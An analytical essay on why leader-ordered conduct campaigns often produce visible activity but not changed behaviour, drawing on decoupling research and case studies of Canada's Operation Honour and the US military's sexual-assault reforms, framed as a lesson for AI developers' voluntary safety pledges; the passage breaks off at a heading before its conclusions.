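# Why Top-Down Conduct Campaigns Fail, and What That Predicts for AI Developers' Safety Pledges

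## What a conduct campaign is and how to tell whether it worked

A conduct campaign is an effort, ordered by an institution's leaders, to change how its members behave. Armies, police forces and companies run them, usually after a scandal, and use mostly the same methods. Leaders issue orders and adopt a slogan. The personnel department writes a code of conduct, trains people in it and opens a hotline for complaints. Companies often add a public pledge, sometimes jointly with competitors.

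American military contractors began a much-copied conduct campaign in the 1980s. After a whistleblower disclosed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks in defense contracting, fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers. This largely succeeded in keeping federal regulators away, according to the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Each signatory promised to write a code, train employees in it, provide a hotline or other way to raise concerns, set up procedures for disclosing its own violations, join forums on best practice, and publish information showing its commitment to these measures, but the promises included no target for reducing fraud.

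AI developers have made similar promises. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, and leading AI developers made such commitments at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks often include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Some have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated level. These promises are only a few years old, and the worst harms they concern have not happened, so there are no such harms to count. Older institutions have run conduct campaigns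 for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, so it makes sense to look at that record first.

### Why policy and practice come apart

Decoupling is the separation of an organization's formal policy from its daily practice. The classic account is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They wanted to explain why formal rules and departments were spreading widely even though research kept finding that people inside organizations broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

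Meyer and Rowan argue that hospitals, schools and companies adopt certain offices, programs and procedures to gain legitimacy, because the public, the courts and funders think a proper organization has them. Adopting them brings support and money whether or not they improve the work. But general rules don't always fit particular cases. A mandated curriculum may not suit the students in a class, and different outside groups may want incompatible things. Managers who enforced every rule and checked every result would create a public record of their own inconsistency, so they stop looking closely. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, turn inspection into ceremony and avoid data on results. As an example of a vague goal, Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," and they add that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

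The arrangement lasts because everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing the job properly, and tact discourages checking. It doesn't require fraud, and the people inside are often committed and work informally to get the job done. Meyer and Rowan also thought that the pressure to decouple depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but they cannot easily do the same with a high school graduate. Misconduct also seems hard for outsiders to judge, since the people who commit it usually hide it. The essay is theoretical, though, and its examples illustrate the argument without testing it.

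Later fieldwork supports the point about motives. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without anyone planning it. A chief executive's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that staff lower in the firm carry out a policy.

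The sociologist Lauren Edelman, in *Working Law* (2016), applied this line of thought to American civil rights law and added a feedback loop. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination without clearly defining it. Edelman's 1992 article, as summarized by the podcast Talking About Organizations in *Organizations and Law* (2024), identified three conditions: the law was ambiguous, it constrained employers' procedures, and its enforcement was weak. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. They set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and when a response survived legal challenge, other employers copied it. Many of these offices had no real authority to change discriminatory behavior.

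Lawyers, and eventually judges, then came to treat the existence of an office or a procedure as a sign that the employer did not discriminate. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that this deference grew over time in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of these structures without examining whether they were adequate. The pattern was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs. Some of the correlation could arise because employers with working grievance procedures may also discriminate less, but judges can't tell whether a procedure works without examining it.

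Edelman's theory allows that some structures do some good. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, Albiston (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Earlier research cited by Krieger and colleagues had already given part of an answer. It found that employers promoted more women and minorities into management when they had agreed to concrete goals and were held accountable for meeting them.

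Krawiec attributes "cosmetic compliance" to financial incentives and courts' limited information. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 set a base fine for a convicted organization and multiply it by a factor between 0.05 and 4, depending on culpability. An "effective" compliance program can cut the fine by up to 60%. But a court judges effectiveness after an offense, when it can easily see the code of conduct, training records and hotline but can hardly tell whether they ever prevented anything. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy these visible parts and keep breaking it. Companies that intend to obey the law must buy them too, because they would be at risk in court without them.

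Only two organizations received a reduced sentence for having an effective program between 1994 and 2001, which seems to count against this argument. Krawiec replies that large firms use their programs earlier, when they negotiate civil settlements and plea agreements, and that most organizations that reach sentencing are small. Krawiec grants that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but a regulator looking from outside cannot easily distinguish their programs from imitations.

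### Activity and outcome

All three accounts imply that institutions most readily publish measures of their activity, such as people trained, policies published and posters printed, when they should measure the outcomes the campaign is for, such as fewer assaults, fewer injuries or less pollution. Leaders control activity directly, so a report on it nearly always shows progress, whereas outcomes can embarrass them. In *Reforms as experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) thought that most administrators were wise, from their own point of view, to limit evaluations to those whose results they could control. Ambiguity and the lack of a good comparison soften criticism when a program has failed.

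Compliance theater is visible compliance activity that leaves the targeted behavior unchanged. It can result from decoupling, where a code exists but nobody follows it. It can also happen when people carry out a policy faithfully but it was the wrong policy, as when every employee attends a training that doesn't affect what they do afterwards. Researchers call this second problem means–ends decoupling and trace the concept to Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). An auditor who checks only whether a company did what it promised would rate such a program a complete success. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) likewise concludes that scholars of corporate social responsibility had concentrated on whether companies implemented their programs and now need to study the effects on the environment and society.

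The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Over 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code by the time Krawiec reviewed the evidence in 2003. One of the better studies in that review consisted of long interviews with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. The employees could not give specific examples of the code changing their behavior, and some had never consulted it. Interviews rely on what people remember and admit, but the studies that used official violations had similar results. Krawiec found only three large ones that tested the kind of program the sentencing guidelines recommend. One compared codes and enforcement mechanisms at 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Another found that programs closely matching the guidelines had no effect on workplace-safety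 violations.

That is little evidence for a general verdict, and Krawiec describes the wider literature as mixed. Some studies of ethics codes do find an effect, but many of those only asked people whether they believed codes mattered, or posed hypothetical dilemmas in a laboratory. Still, people knew strikingly little about programs that the law was rewarding so generously.

### Why official reports mislead

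When an institution does publish an outcome, it is most often the number of official reports, which is easy to misread. That number equals the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate, the share of incidents that somebody officially reports. Leaders who start a campaign want fewer incidents, but they also urge victims and witnesses to come forward, and if people believe them, the reporting rate goes up.

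Suppose an army has 1,000 incidents of sexual assault in one year, and victims report 10% of them, or 100. The army then runs a campaign. The next year there are 700 incidents, and victims report 20% of them, or 140. Incidents have fallen by 30% but reports have risen by 40%, so a journalist who had only the reports would conclude that the problem was getting worse.

Reports can also fall when behavior has not changed. If people learn that those who complain suffer for it, they stop complaining, and the leaders can announce a success. A rise or fall in reports therefore means little without an independent estimate of how much misconduct there was.

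That estimate usually measures prevalence, the share of people who experienced misconduct in a given period. Researchers survey a large sample of members in confidence, including those who never filed a complaint, as Statistics Canada did during Operation Honour, the Canadian military's campaign against sexual misconduct from 2015 to 2021. Surveys can mislead, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and a change in the wording can look like a change in behavior. Prevalence also counts people, not incidents, so someone harassed five times counts once. But a survey that repeats the same questions every few years avoids the main defect of official reports, which is that they depend on people's willingness to file a complaint. Dividing reports by the survey's estimate of incidents also gives the reporting rate, so an analyst can see whether the number of incidents or the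 share reported has changed.

### Peaks, volunteers and comparison groups

Misconduct can fall after a campaign for reasons unrelated to it. The textbook example is Connecticut's crackdown on speeding, which began at the end of 1955 after an unusually deadly year on the state's roads. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) uses the episode to show what can be learned from a quasi-experiment, an analysis that looks for a policy's effect without having assigned the policy at random. Road deaths vary from year to year, and a year bad enough to provoke a crackdown was probably bad partly by chance. Some decline was therefore likely even without the crackdown. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

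Conduct campaigns are prone to the same illusion because leaders launch them when things look worst. It is most serious where the number of incidents is small and erratic, as with fatal shootings by one city's police. It matters less where publicity peaked but the misconduct itself had been steady for years.

The simplest protection is a long run of figures from before the campaign, which shows how much the numbers varied without it. Comparison with similar places helps separate the campaign's effect from wider changes. Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, compared Connecticut's traffic deaths with those of Massachusetts, Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey. Anything that made driving safer across the region would appear in all five states, whereas an effect of the crackdown would appear only in Connecticut. But this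 comparison does not by itself rule out regression to the mean, because the neighbors, unlike Connecticut, were not chosen for having just had a terrible year.

Comparison is harder when institutions choose for themselves whether to reform. Their choice can make a useless reform look effective if the best-run institutions volunteer, or a useful one look harmful if the most troubled do. The workplace-safety study in Krawiec's review found one robust correlation, which was that companies with more of the recommended compliance structures had more willful and repeat violations. The study suggested that some firms were using the structures to hide management's part in deliberate lawbreaking or to reduce the firm's liability for it. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if companies with a history of violations were under the most pressure to build compliance programs.

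Randomized trials deal with both traps. Researchers randomly choose which people or units get the training now and which get it later or not at all. Both groups then contain roughly equal numbers of volunteers, laggards and units coming off a bad year, so any regression to the mean affects both groups alike. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the training caused the difference. The method suits a course or a new procedure that a police force can give to some officers before others. It is much less useful for a new commander, a court order or a public pledge, which reach the whole institution on the same day. For those, researchers must rely on long time series and carefully matched comparison groups, and their conclusions are less reliable when the groups are poorly matched.

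## Canada's Operation Honour, 2015 to 2021

General Jonathan Vance, the head of Canada's armed forces, launched Operation Honour against sexual misconduct in August 2015. His order went to every unit, so there are no units outside the campaign to compare with the rest. The case is still unusually well documented, with three large confidential surveys, an outside audit, two reviews by retired Supreme Court justices and six reports from a monitor.

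### The Deschamps review and Vance's order

The military had already made a similar effort after press reports of sexual misconduct in the late 1990s, issuing directives and holding training over several years. When a national cover story reported in 2014 that the problem was widespread, most members and leaders dismissed it as exaggerated. They found it hard to believe the earlier effort had failed, according to the Canadian Armed Forces' *Context of the CAF's Sexual Misconduct Problem*, a chapter of the operation's fourth progress report, from 2019. An internal review resolved little, and the head of the armed forces asked Marie Deschamps, a former Supreme Court justice, to conduct an external investigation.

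In her March 2015 report, Deschamps described a sexualized culture that was hostile to women and to gay and transgender members, and that made serious harassment and assault more likely. Official policy already demanded respect for everyone's dignity, but many members' experience was quite different, a clear case of decoupling. The most ambitious of her ten recommendations was to create an independent center outside the armed forces. It would help victims confidentially without requiring them to file a complaint. It would also receive reports, oversee training, monitor accountability and collect data.

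The military publicly accepted all ten recommendations but then built a much smaller centre than they called for. The new Sexual Misconduct Response Centre, which was in the defense department but outside the chain of command, offered support by phone and email and referred callers elsewhere. Most of the other duties went to a team inside the military. Senior leaders later told auditors that the military's own leaders had to perform those duties, because any other arrangement would undermine governance and accountability.

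Vance took command in July 2015 and declared, "This stops now." He raised the goal from addressing sexual misconduct to eliminating it, and he used the format of a military operation because members understood it instinctively. The first progress report (Canadian Armed Forces, 2016) described four lines of effort: understand the problem, respond to incidents, support victims and prevent new incidents through better policy and training. Each commander had to write matching orders for subordinates and confirm that this was done. Vance promised to hold leaders accountable for failures that let the behavior continue.

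The order also allowed about two years before the effort became routine. Commanders would enforce the existing rules while the center opened, and revised policies and training would follow, with results due by July 2017. In the last phase, the regular organization would take over the special team's coordinating work, and commanders would keep overseeing values and discipline. A year after the July 2017 deadline, the military still had no single policy on sexual misconduct.

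### The 2018 audit

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Inappropriate Sexual Behaviour* (2018) examined whether the military was responding adequately to victims and working to understand and prevent misconduct. The auditors visited nine locations, consulted more than 350 people and sampled 46 of 380 military police cases. They did not examine how military courts handled cases after charges, and they said they were not judging whether the operation had succeeded. Their conclusion that the military had not yet fully accomplished what it intended concerns the quality of the response, not whether misconduct fell.

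Support for victims was inconsistent. In 31 of the 46 police cases, investigators had skipped at least one required step, such as giving the victim information about services or a monthly update. Investigators were supposed to close each case within 30 days, but they met this deadline in only 4 of the 35 closed cases, and the others took seven months on average. In July 2018 the military police dropped the deadline and instead asked for a written explanation whenever a case had gone 30 days without meaningful work. The auditors also read 53 sets of personnel and complaint files, and in 21 of them the victim had experienced fear, distress, lack of support, reprisal or blame.

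The duty to report did some of the clearest damage. Military regulations already required every member to report any breach of the rules, and Vance's order reinforced this. A victim who confided in a colleague or commander could therefore lose control of what happened next. Third parties had made the report in 34 of the 46 police cases, and in four cases a commanding officer had pressured an unwilling victim to come forward. Some victims wanted only an apology or an end to the behavior, so they avoided anyone who might start a formal process. Some commanders quietly broke the rule to respect victims' wishes. The duty to report therefore probably hid some of the incidents it was meant to reveal. Of the 46 cases, 10 led to charges and 28 lacked sufficient evidence, often because the victim would not give a statement.

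Commanders without expertise delivered most of the training, and nobody assessed whether they were suitable, even though Deschamps had reported a common view that many of the trainers were complicit. Members were told to stop but got different accounts of which behaviour was prohibited, and many spoke of "Operation HONOUR fatigue." Some women felt isolated because male colleagues were afraid to interact with them. Members also told the auditors that they, or people they knew, behaved better when they thought someone was watching and went back to normal among like-minded people. An improved workshop, designed with experts, was fully available from April 2018, but the military did not make it mandatory for everyone.

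Senior leaders could not know whether any of this was working. Vance had promised an external advisory council and a steering committee in 2016. The council first met in June 2018, and the steering committee had still not met by the time of the audit. The military had no system for measuring results, and its leaders thought much better of the operation than lower-ranking members did.

### What the military thought had worked

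The Canadian Armed Forces conceded much of this in its 2019 report, *Operation HONOUR—What Worked and What Did Not*. The report lists as successes greater awareness, a larger support center, better tracking of incidents, specialized police teams, more help for victims in court-martial cases and new training for bystanders. Its list of failures includes the delayed policy, the lack of a campaign plan, member fatigue and slow consultation with victims. The military also acknowledged that leaders had paid too much attention to the number of incidents reported because they had no plan against which to judge performance. Better support for victims is a real gain, but most of the listed successes are activities, and none is a fall in misconduct.

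The military and its auditors disagreed more about what the facts meant than about the facts themselves. The military counted a rise in third-party reports as an essential part of positive culture change, while the auditors had found third parties overriding victims' wishes. The military also wanted to integrate the support center more closely into its work while protecting the center's independence. Deschamps had wanted the center to be outside the military and to have far wider powers. In the military's account, the main remedy was patience, because attitudes take years to change and behavior adopted under direct supervision reverts once the supervision ends.

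The operation ended before those years had passed. Vance retired in January 2021, and in February Global News reported allegations of inappropriate behavior with women under his command, which he denied. His successor stepped aside the same month during a separate investigation, which ended without charges. The acting head of the armed forces closed Operation Honour in March. A year later, Vance pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for trying to persuade a woman to lie to military investigators about their relationship. The plea did not settle the other allegations. The judge granted him a conditional discharge, which leaves no conviction on the record if the person meets the conditions.

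### What the surveys can show

Statistics Canada surveyed military members in 2016, 2018 and 2022. *Sexual misconduct in the Canadian Armed Forces, 2022* (Cotter and Burczycka, 2023) compares the results for the Regular Force, which has roughly 55,000 full-time members.

| Regular Force | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced sexual assault in the past 12 months | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
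| Women | 4.8% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Men | 1.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Victims who said someone in authority learned of an assault | 23% | 25% | 21% |
| Personally experienced sexualized or discriminatory behavior | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Witnessed or experienced such behavior | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Response rate | 61% | 52% | 33% |

The 2016 survey asked about the year up to spring 2016, most of which came after Vance's order, so there is no proper baseline. The military had planned a survey every two years, but none took place in 2020. The next survey ran from October 2022 to January 2023 and covers a period that began after the operation had ended. The operation lasted about five and a half years, but the only two surveys that measured it came from the first three.

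The prevalence of sexual assault did not change meaningfully between the 2016 and 2018 readings. Milder misconduct declined a little. Fewer members witnessed or experienced sexualized or discriminatory behavior in 2018, and slightly fewer were its targets. The military may have curbed some crude talk, but the pattern would look similar if the behavior had gone underground, as members described.

The auditors counted about 40 official complaints in 2015 and about 300 in 2017, and the military took the increase as a sign of trust. Prevalence was flat, so the increase did not come from a surge in assaults. But the share of victims who said that someone in authority knew about the incident also barely changed. Some of the new complaints concerned incidents from many years earlier, and many came from third parties. The operation's definition of misconduct was also broad, covering everything from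 jokes to assault. Some victims surely did come forward because they trusted the new system, but the surveys give no sign that victims in general became more likely to report.

The doubling of assaults by 2022 is harder to interpret. Only a third of members answered that survey, and victims may have been more willing than others to take part. Under the extreme assumption that nobody who ignored the surveys had been assaulted, prevalence would have been about 1.0% in 2016, 0.8% in 2018 and 1.2% in 2022, and much of the increase would disappear. But Statistics Canada ran extra checks and concluded that the Regular Force results were representative and comparable with earlier years, though it advised against such comparisons for part-time reservists.

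Members may also have become quicker to recognize misconduct. In 2022, 53% of those who had witnessed or experienced inappropriate sexual comments found them offensive, up from 32% in 2016. Greater recognition could affect answers about unwanted touching, which made up most of the assaults, but it is a much weaker explanation for sexual attacks, where the perpetrator uses or attempts force. The prevalence of such attacks among women was 0.8% in 2018 and 1.8% in 2022, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian Armed Forces Regular Force members who were sexually assaulted*. Contacts with the support center also rose sharply in late 2021 and early 2022, although publicity about senior officers could have caused some of that increase.

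Assaults probably increased, but the surveys can't show why, because the operation had ended, the pandemic had changed working life, and there was no comparable force without a campaign. Still, the surveys make it hard to argue that Operation Honour produced a lasting reduction.

The reporting rate fell in 2022 at least partly because the mix of victims changed. Men made up about two-thirds of victims, a larger share than before, and were less likely than women to report an assault (17% against 30%). Neither group's rate had changed significantly. In earlier surveys, victims who did not report most often said they had resolved the matter themselves. In 2022 the most common reason, which 41% gave, was that reporting would make no difference. Among those who did report, about two-thirds said they had suffered for it, most often through exclusion, bullying or other bad reactions from fellow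 members.

### Arbour's diagnosis and the external monitor

In 2021 the government asked another former Supreme Court justice, Louise Arbour, to conduct a wider review. Her 2022 report described the military as a "totally self-regulated, self-administered organization, entirely reliant on deference to hierarchy." *External Monitor Report* (Therrien, 2025) quotes the passage and describes what became of Arbour's 48 recommendations. Vance had used the chain of command to drive change, but Arbour thought the military's dependence on it and its insularity were among the main obstacles.

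Arbour's most far-reaching recommendation was to end military jurisdiction over sexual offences under the Criminal Code. In 1998, Parliament had let the military share that jurisdiction with the civilian system, so a case could stay inside the organization that employed both the victim and the accused. (The United States instead took the decision to prosecute away from commanders.) Arbour also wanted to increase outside influence by letting members go to the Canadian Human Rights Commission without first exhausting internal procedures, giving civilians a say in senior promotions, and having an external monitor report on progress. But she saw advantages in keeping the support center within the defense department, where it reported to the top civilian official and could get leaders' attention.

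Military police began transferring cases to civilian forces in 2021. By September 2025 they had transferred 236 and kept 157, mainly because victims preferred the military police or did not want a criminal investigation at the time. In an earlier count that Therrien published, reported in Law360 Canada's *‘External monitor’ sees progress & challenges in military’s handling*, military police had kept 308 of 550 cases. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since the number of cases kept could hardly have fallen from 308 to 157.

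A first bill to end the military's jurisdiction died when Parliament was prorogued. In September 2025 the government introduced another, Bill C-11, which covers offences committed within Canada. On June 15, 2026, military police stopped accepting complaints of Criminal Code sexual offences in anticipation of the bill's passage, according to The Canadian Press' *Military police directed to stop accepting sexual offence complaints* (2026). A week earlier, The Canadian Press had reported that some survivors objected to the bill because it would narrow their options.

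In October 2022, Jocelyne Therrien became the independent monitor, a person outside the military's chain of authority who checks whether it has carried out reforms and publishes the findings. In her sixth and last report, in November 2025, she concluded that the military had substantively acted on most of Arbour's recommendations. It had repealed the duty to report in June 2024, introduced a probationary period in which it could quickly dismiss unsuitable recruits, begun offering victims free legal advice, and started collecting records of past misconduct for promotion decisions. Therrien had full access to the information she needed and saw "genuine effort" from leaders.

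Her criticisms resemble those made during Operation Honour. A new policy on personal relationships, an issue Deschamps had raised in 2015, was still in final review. Officers without relevant expertise wrote policy, then moved to another posting after two or three years. Complaint records were spread across several databases, so the military did not know the scope of the problem or how many complaints it had resolved. In a 2023 internal survey, only 29% of women and 48% of men agreed that the military held people who commit sexual misconduct accountable.

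Therrien's job was to track the military's progress on the recommendations, so her reports are much stronger evidence that its rules changed than that behavior did. In the last report of her mandate, she wrote that the effect of many of the changes would not be clear for years, and she described the defense department's own review office as well placed to continue the monitoring.

### Poor execution, or a hierarchy policing itself

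One explanation for the operation's failure is that the military ran it badly. The auditors and the military's own report provide plenty of evidence, including the missing plan and the untrained trainers. Even the well-regarded workshop had reached only about 16,000 people by the time of the 2022 survey report, in a force of more than 80,000. The military could have avoided some of the faults without changing the chain of command by hiring experts to teach, giving each victim a case manager and measuring results from the start.

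But several of the worst faults came from deliberate choices. The military publicly accepted a recommendation to give outsiders control of training, data and accountability, but kept most of those powers. It had also gone through the same sequence of scandal, directives and training in the 1990s. Deschamps warned of this "crisis cycle" in her foreword to the first progress report. The military probably had a reason for repeating its mistakes, since it had good advice the second time.

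Arbour's explanation is that a complaint inside a hierarchy often has to pass through people with power over the victim and an interest in the unit's reputation. In 2022, 38% of assault victims said that a supervisor or someone of higher rank was responsible for at least one assault, and about a third of those who reported an assault said it had hurt their careers. The military's top officer, who had promised to hold every leader accountable, later admitted to obstructing an investigation that concerned him.

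Still, the claim that a command hierarchy cannot police itself is too strong. About 7% of military victims reported an assault to military police, while about 6% of sexual assaults in the wider population were reported to civilian police. The first figure counts victims and the second counts incidents, but they are not evidence that the military did worse. Civilian jurisdiction is no guarantee either. Civilian courts had been responsible for such offences in Canada until Parliament gave the military jurisdiction, around the time the scandals of the 1990s broke. Civilian overseers also had a chance to act on Vance. The military's ombudsman testified in 2021 that he had tried three years earlier to show the defense minister evidence about the general, and that the minister refused to look at it. The minister said politicians should stay out of investigations.

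A narrower version of Arbour's view fits the evidence better. The military raised awareness, improved services and rewrote rules under its own authority. It was much worse at judging itself, and for most of the operation nobody outside had both the information and the standing to contradict its leaders. Therrien's appointment partly filled that gap, and some long-delayed changes, such as the repeal of the duty to report, came during her term. It is not known whether these changes reduced misconduct. As of April 2026, the Government of Canada's *Research, data and analysis on sexual misconduct* listed no prevalence survey after the one from 2022.

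## The US military's campaign against sexual assault

The United States has a much longer survey record than Canada. The Defense Department began its campaign in 2005 and surveyed active-duty troops about sexual assault nine times between 2006 and 2025. In 2023 it took prosecution decisions away from commanders but kept the cases in military courts, whereas Canada chose to move them to the civilian justice system.

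### Two ways to report

The campaign followed scandals at the Air Force Academy and among troops deployed to the Middle East. The Defense Department set up the Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office to write policy and track results. Leaders declared "zero tolerance," all service members had to take training, and bases appointed coordinators to help victims.

The most original part of the campaign let victims choose between two kinds of report. A victim who makes a restricted report tells a coordinator, a victim advocate or a health care provider, and gets medical care and counseling without starting an investigation or being named to the commander. An unrestricted report provides the same help but also notifies the command and starts a criminal investigation. Victims can therefore get help without losing control of the case, which happened to many victims under Canada's duty to report.

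The drawback is that investigators can't pursue a restricted report. By the end of fiscal year 2025, 37% of the year's 7,998 reports were still restricted, up from 25% in 2015, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026). Victims can later convert a restricted report to an unrestricted one, and 17% did so that year. Since 2019 they have also been able to describe a suspect anonymously so that investigators can look for repeat offenders. By September 2025, 3,571 submissions had produced 203 matches.

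### Nine surveys, three measures

The Department of War's *Appendix C* gives the survey estimates for active-duty troops. Its reporting rates compare service members' reports with the estimated number of victims.

| Survey | Women | Men | Estimated victims | Reporting rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6.8% | 1.8% | 34,200 | – | Single question |
| 2010 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 19,300 | 13% | Single question |
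| 2012 | 6.1% | 1.2% | 26,000 | 11% | Single question |
| 2014 | 4.9% | 0.9% | 20,300 | 23% | RAND |
| 2016 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 14,900 | 32% | RAND |
| 2018 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 20,500 | 30% | RAND |
| 2021 | 8.4% | 1.5% | 35,900 | 20% | New list of behaviors |
| 2023 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 29,000 | 25% | New list of behaviors |
| 2025 | 4.3% | 1.0% | 20,500 | 33% | New list of behaviors |

The RAND Corporation, a research organization, designed the 2014 measure to follow military criminal law more closely, and its results were statistically comparable with those from the older question. The department rewrote the measure again for 2021 but never tested the new version against the old ones, so it warns against comparing results since 2021 with anything earlier. The new wording may explain some or all of the rise from 6.2% of women in 2018 to 8.4% in 2021. For the same reason, nobody can say whether the 2025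 rate of 4.3% is an improvement on 2018.

The comparison from 2006 to 2018 is sounder. Prevalence among women fell, rose, fell and rose again, ending only slightly below where it started. Among men it fell by more than half, mostly before 2010. The first survey came a year after the campaign began, so it isn't a true baseline, and Baker (2008) reported in *Defense Department Releases Gender Relations Survey* that about 23,000 of the 70,000 people surveyed responded.

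The campaign did better at getting victims to report assaults. Between 2012 and 2016, service members' reports rose by 70% while the estimated number of victims fell by more than 40%.

### What the reviewers found

Congress passed 249 requirements on military sexual assault from 2004 to 2019, and the armed forces met most of them. But *Sexual Assault* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that assaults were still increasing and that the Defense Department did not oversee its own efforts well enough. The GAO had already criticized the department's prevention strategy in 2015 for not connecting its activities to the outcomes the department wanted.

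RAND's analysis of the 2014 survey suggested that the local environment affects the risk of sexual assault. RAND estimated that more than 10% of women at each of the Navy's highest-risk locations, most of them ships, experienced an assault in a single year, compared with 6.5% of Navy women overall. Assault was also more common where harassment was more common, but this is a correlation, and bad leadership could cause both. Still, in the 2025 survey, 39% of women who experienced an assault said the same person had sexually harassed them beforehand.

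Retaliation has been just as persistent. More than half of the women who reported an assault in 2014 told RAND they had suffered some form of retaliation. In 2025 the figure was 53%, down from 63% in 2023. Much of this behavior is legal. *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of women who reported had experiences that met the legal criteria for retaliation. Among women who did not report, 46% thought nothing would be done and 44% feared consequences from coworkers.

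In April 2020 a fellow soldier murdered Specialist Vanessa Guillén at Fort Hood, Texas, after supervisors failed to act on months of sexual harassment. The case led to much larger reforms. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed an Independent Review Commission, which reported in July 2021 that troops had lost trust in the system and that military justice was not equipped to handle these crimes. Commanders thought their units were healthier than junior members did. Annual training was often a formality, and many victim advocates did the job alongside other duties.

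The commission also found that commanders gained little from preventing assault. Their careers depended mainly on operational performance, and most would move to another post before any improvement in a unit's climate became visible. The commission recommended that performance evaluations cover unit climate, that the department hire full-time prevention specialists, and that independent prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

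### How charging decisions left the chain of command

Before the reform, a senior commander decided whether a sexual assault case went to court-martial, with advice from a military lawyer. The accused and often the victim served under that commander. Congress enacted a law in December 2021 that gave the decision to special trial counsel, military prosecutors whose offices answer to the civilian head of each service. Myers (2023) reported in *Sexual assault prosecutions officially out of the chain of command* that the change took effect for new offenses on December 28, 2023.

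A case now moves through the system as follows:

1. A victim makes an unrestricted report, and military criminal investigators, who are outside the unit, gather evidence.
2. A special trial counsel decides whether the allegation is a "covered offense." The list includes murder, kidnapping, sexual assault and domestic violence, and Task & Purpose reported that sexual harassment charges were a later addition.
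3. If it is, the prosecutor alone decides whether to send the charge to trial. The prosecutor can also take over related allegations, including minor misconduct by the victim, such as underage drinking.
4. If the prosecutor declines, the case goes back to the commander, who can impose lesser discipline or pursue other charges but cannot send the covered offense to trial.

The last limit affected a case in which the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals ruled that a commander had improperly sent a sexual harassment charge to court-martial after a special trial counsel had declined to do so. Commanders keep authority over older incidents unless a prosecutor chooses to take them.

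Senior officers had resisted this change for years. They argued that commanders are responsible for everything in their units, including discipline, and cannot do that job without the power to punish. Troops might take orders less seriously from someone who has to refer serious crimes to a distant lawyer. Congress would also find it harder to blame commanders for a bad climate after taking away one of their main tools. Some officers said commanders were willing to try difficult cases that a career prosecutor would drop. In 2014, a Senate bill to make a similar change won 55 votes, five short of the 60 it needed.

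Supporters replied that commanders had held this power throughout the campaign and had made little progress. They argued that deciding whether evidence can support a conviction is a lawyer's job, and that a commander who knows the accused or worries about the unit's reputation has a conflict of interest. The reform left commanders in charge of training, climate and most other discipline. General Mark Milley, then the country's top officer, dropped his opposition in 2021 because years of effort had not solved the problem.

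The record since then doesn't fully support either side. While commanders still made the decision, the share of sexual assault cases in which the military brought court-martial charges fell from 33% in 2015 to 16% in 2023, so it is hard to argue that they were unusually eager to prosecute. But the share kept falling after the reform, to 10% in 2025. Over the decade, administrative discharges and similar measures rose from 7% to 23% of cases. Prosecutors may be rejecting weak cases that would have ended in acquittal, or they may be too cautious. They also have no obvious advantage in trust, since 44% of women in the 2025 survey expected a special trial counsel to treat them fairly. The GAO warned that the services could not assess whether their new career paths for litigators were working.

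### A paid prevention workforce

The same 2021 law created a full-time workforce to prevent assaults. Its members study surveys of unit climate, look for risks such as heavy drinking or hostility, and advise commanders on what to change. They also work on suicide, domestic violence and child abuse, because these problems often share causes. The department planned to hire about 2,500 specialists, introduced a professional credential for them and sent evaluation teams to bases and ships.

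By May 2025 the military had 1,146 specialists, less than half the planned number. Evaluators found that staff shortages and competing duties made their work inconsistent across bases. Specialists can tell a commander that a unit is in trouble, but the commander decides how to respond.

A separate reform, approved in July 2024, moves the coordinators and advocates who help assault victims out of the chain of command and replaces most part-timers with full-time staff.

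### Did the reforms reduce assaults?

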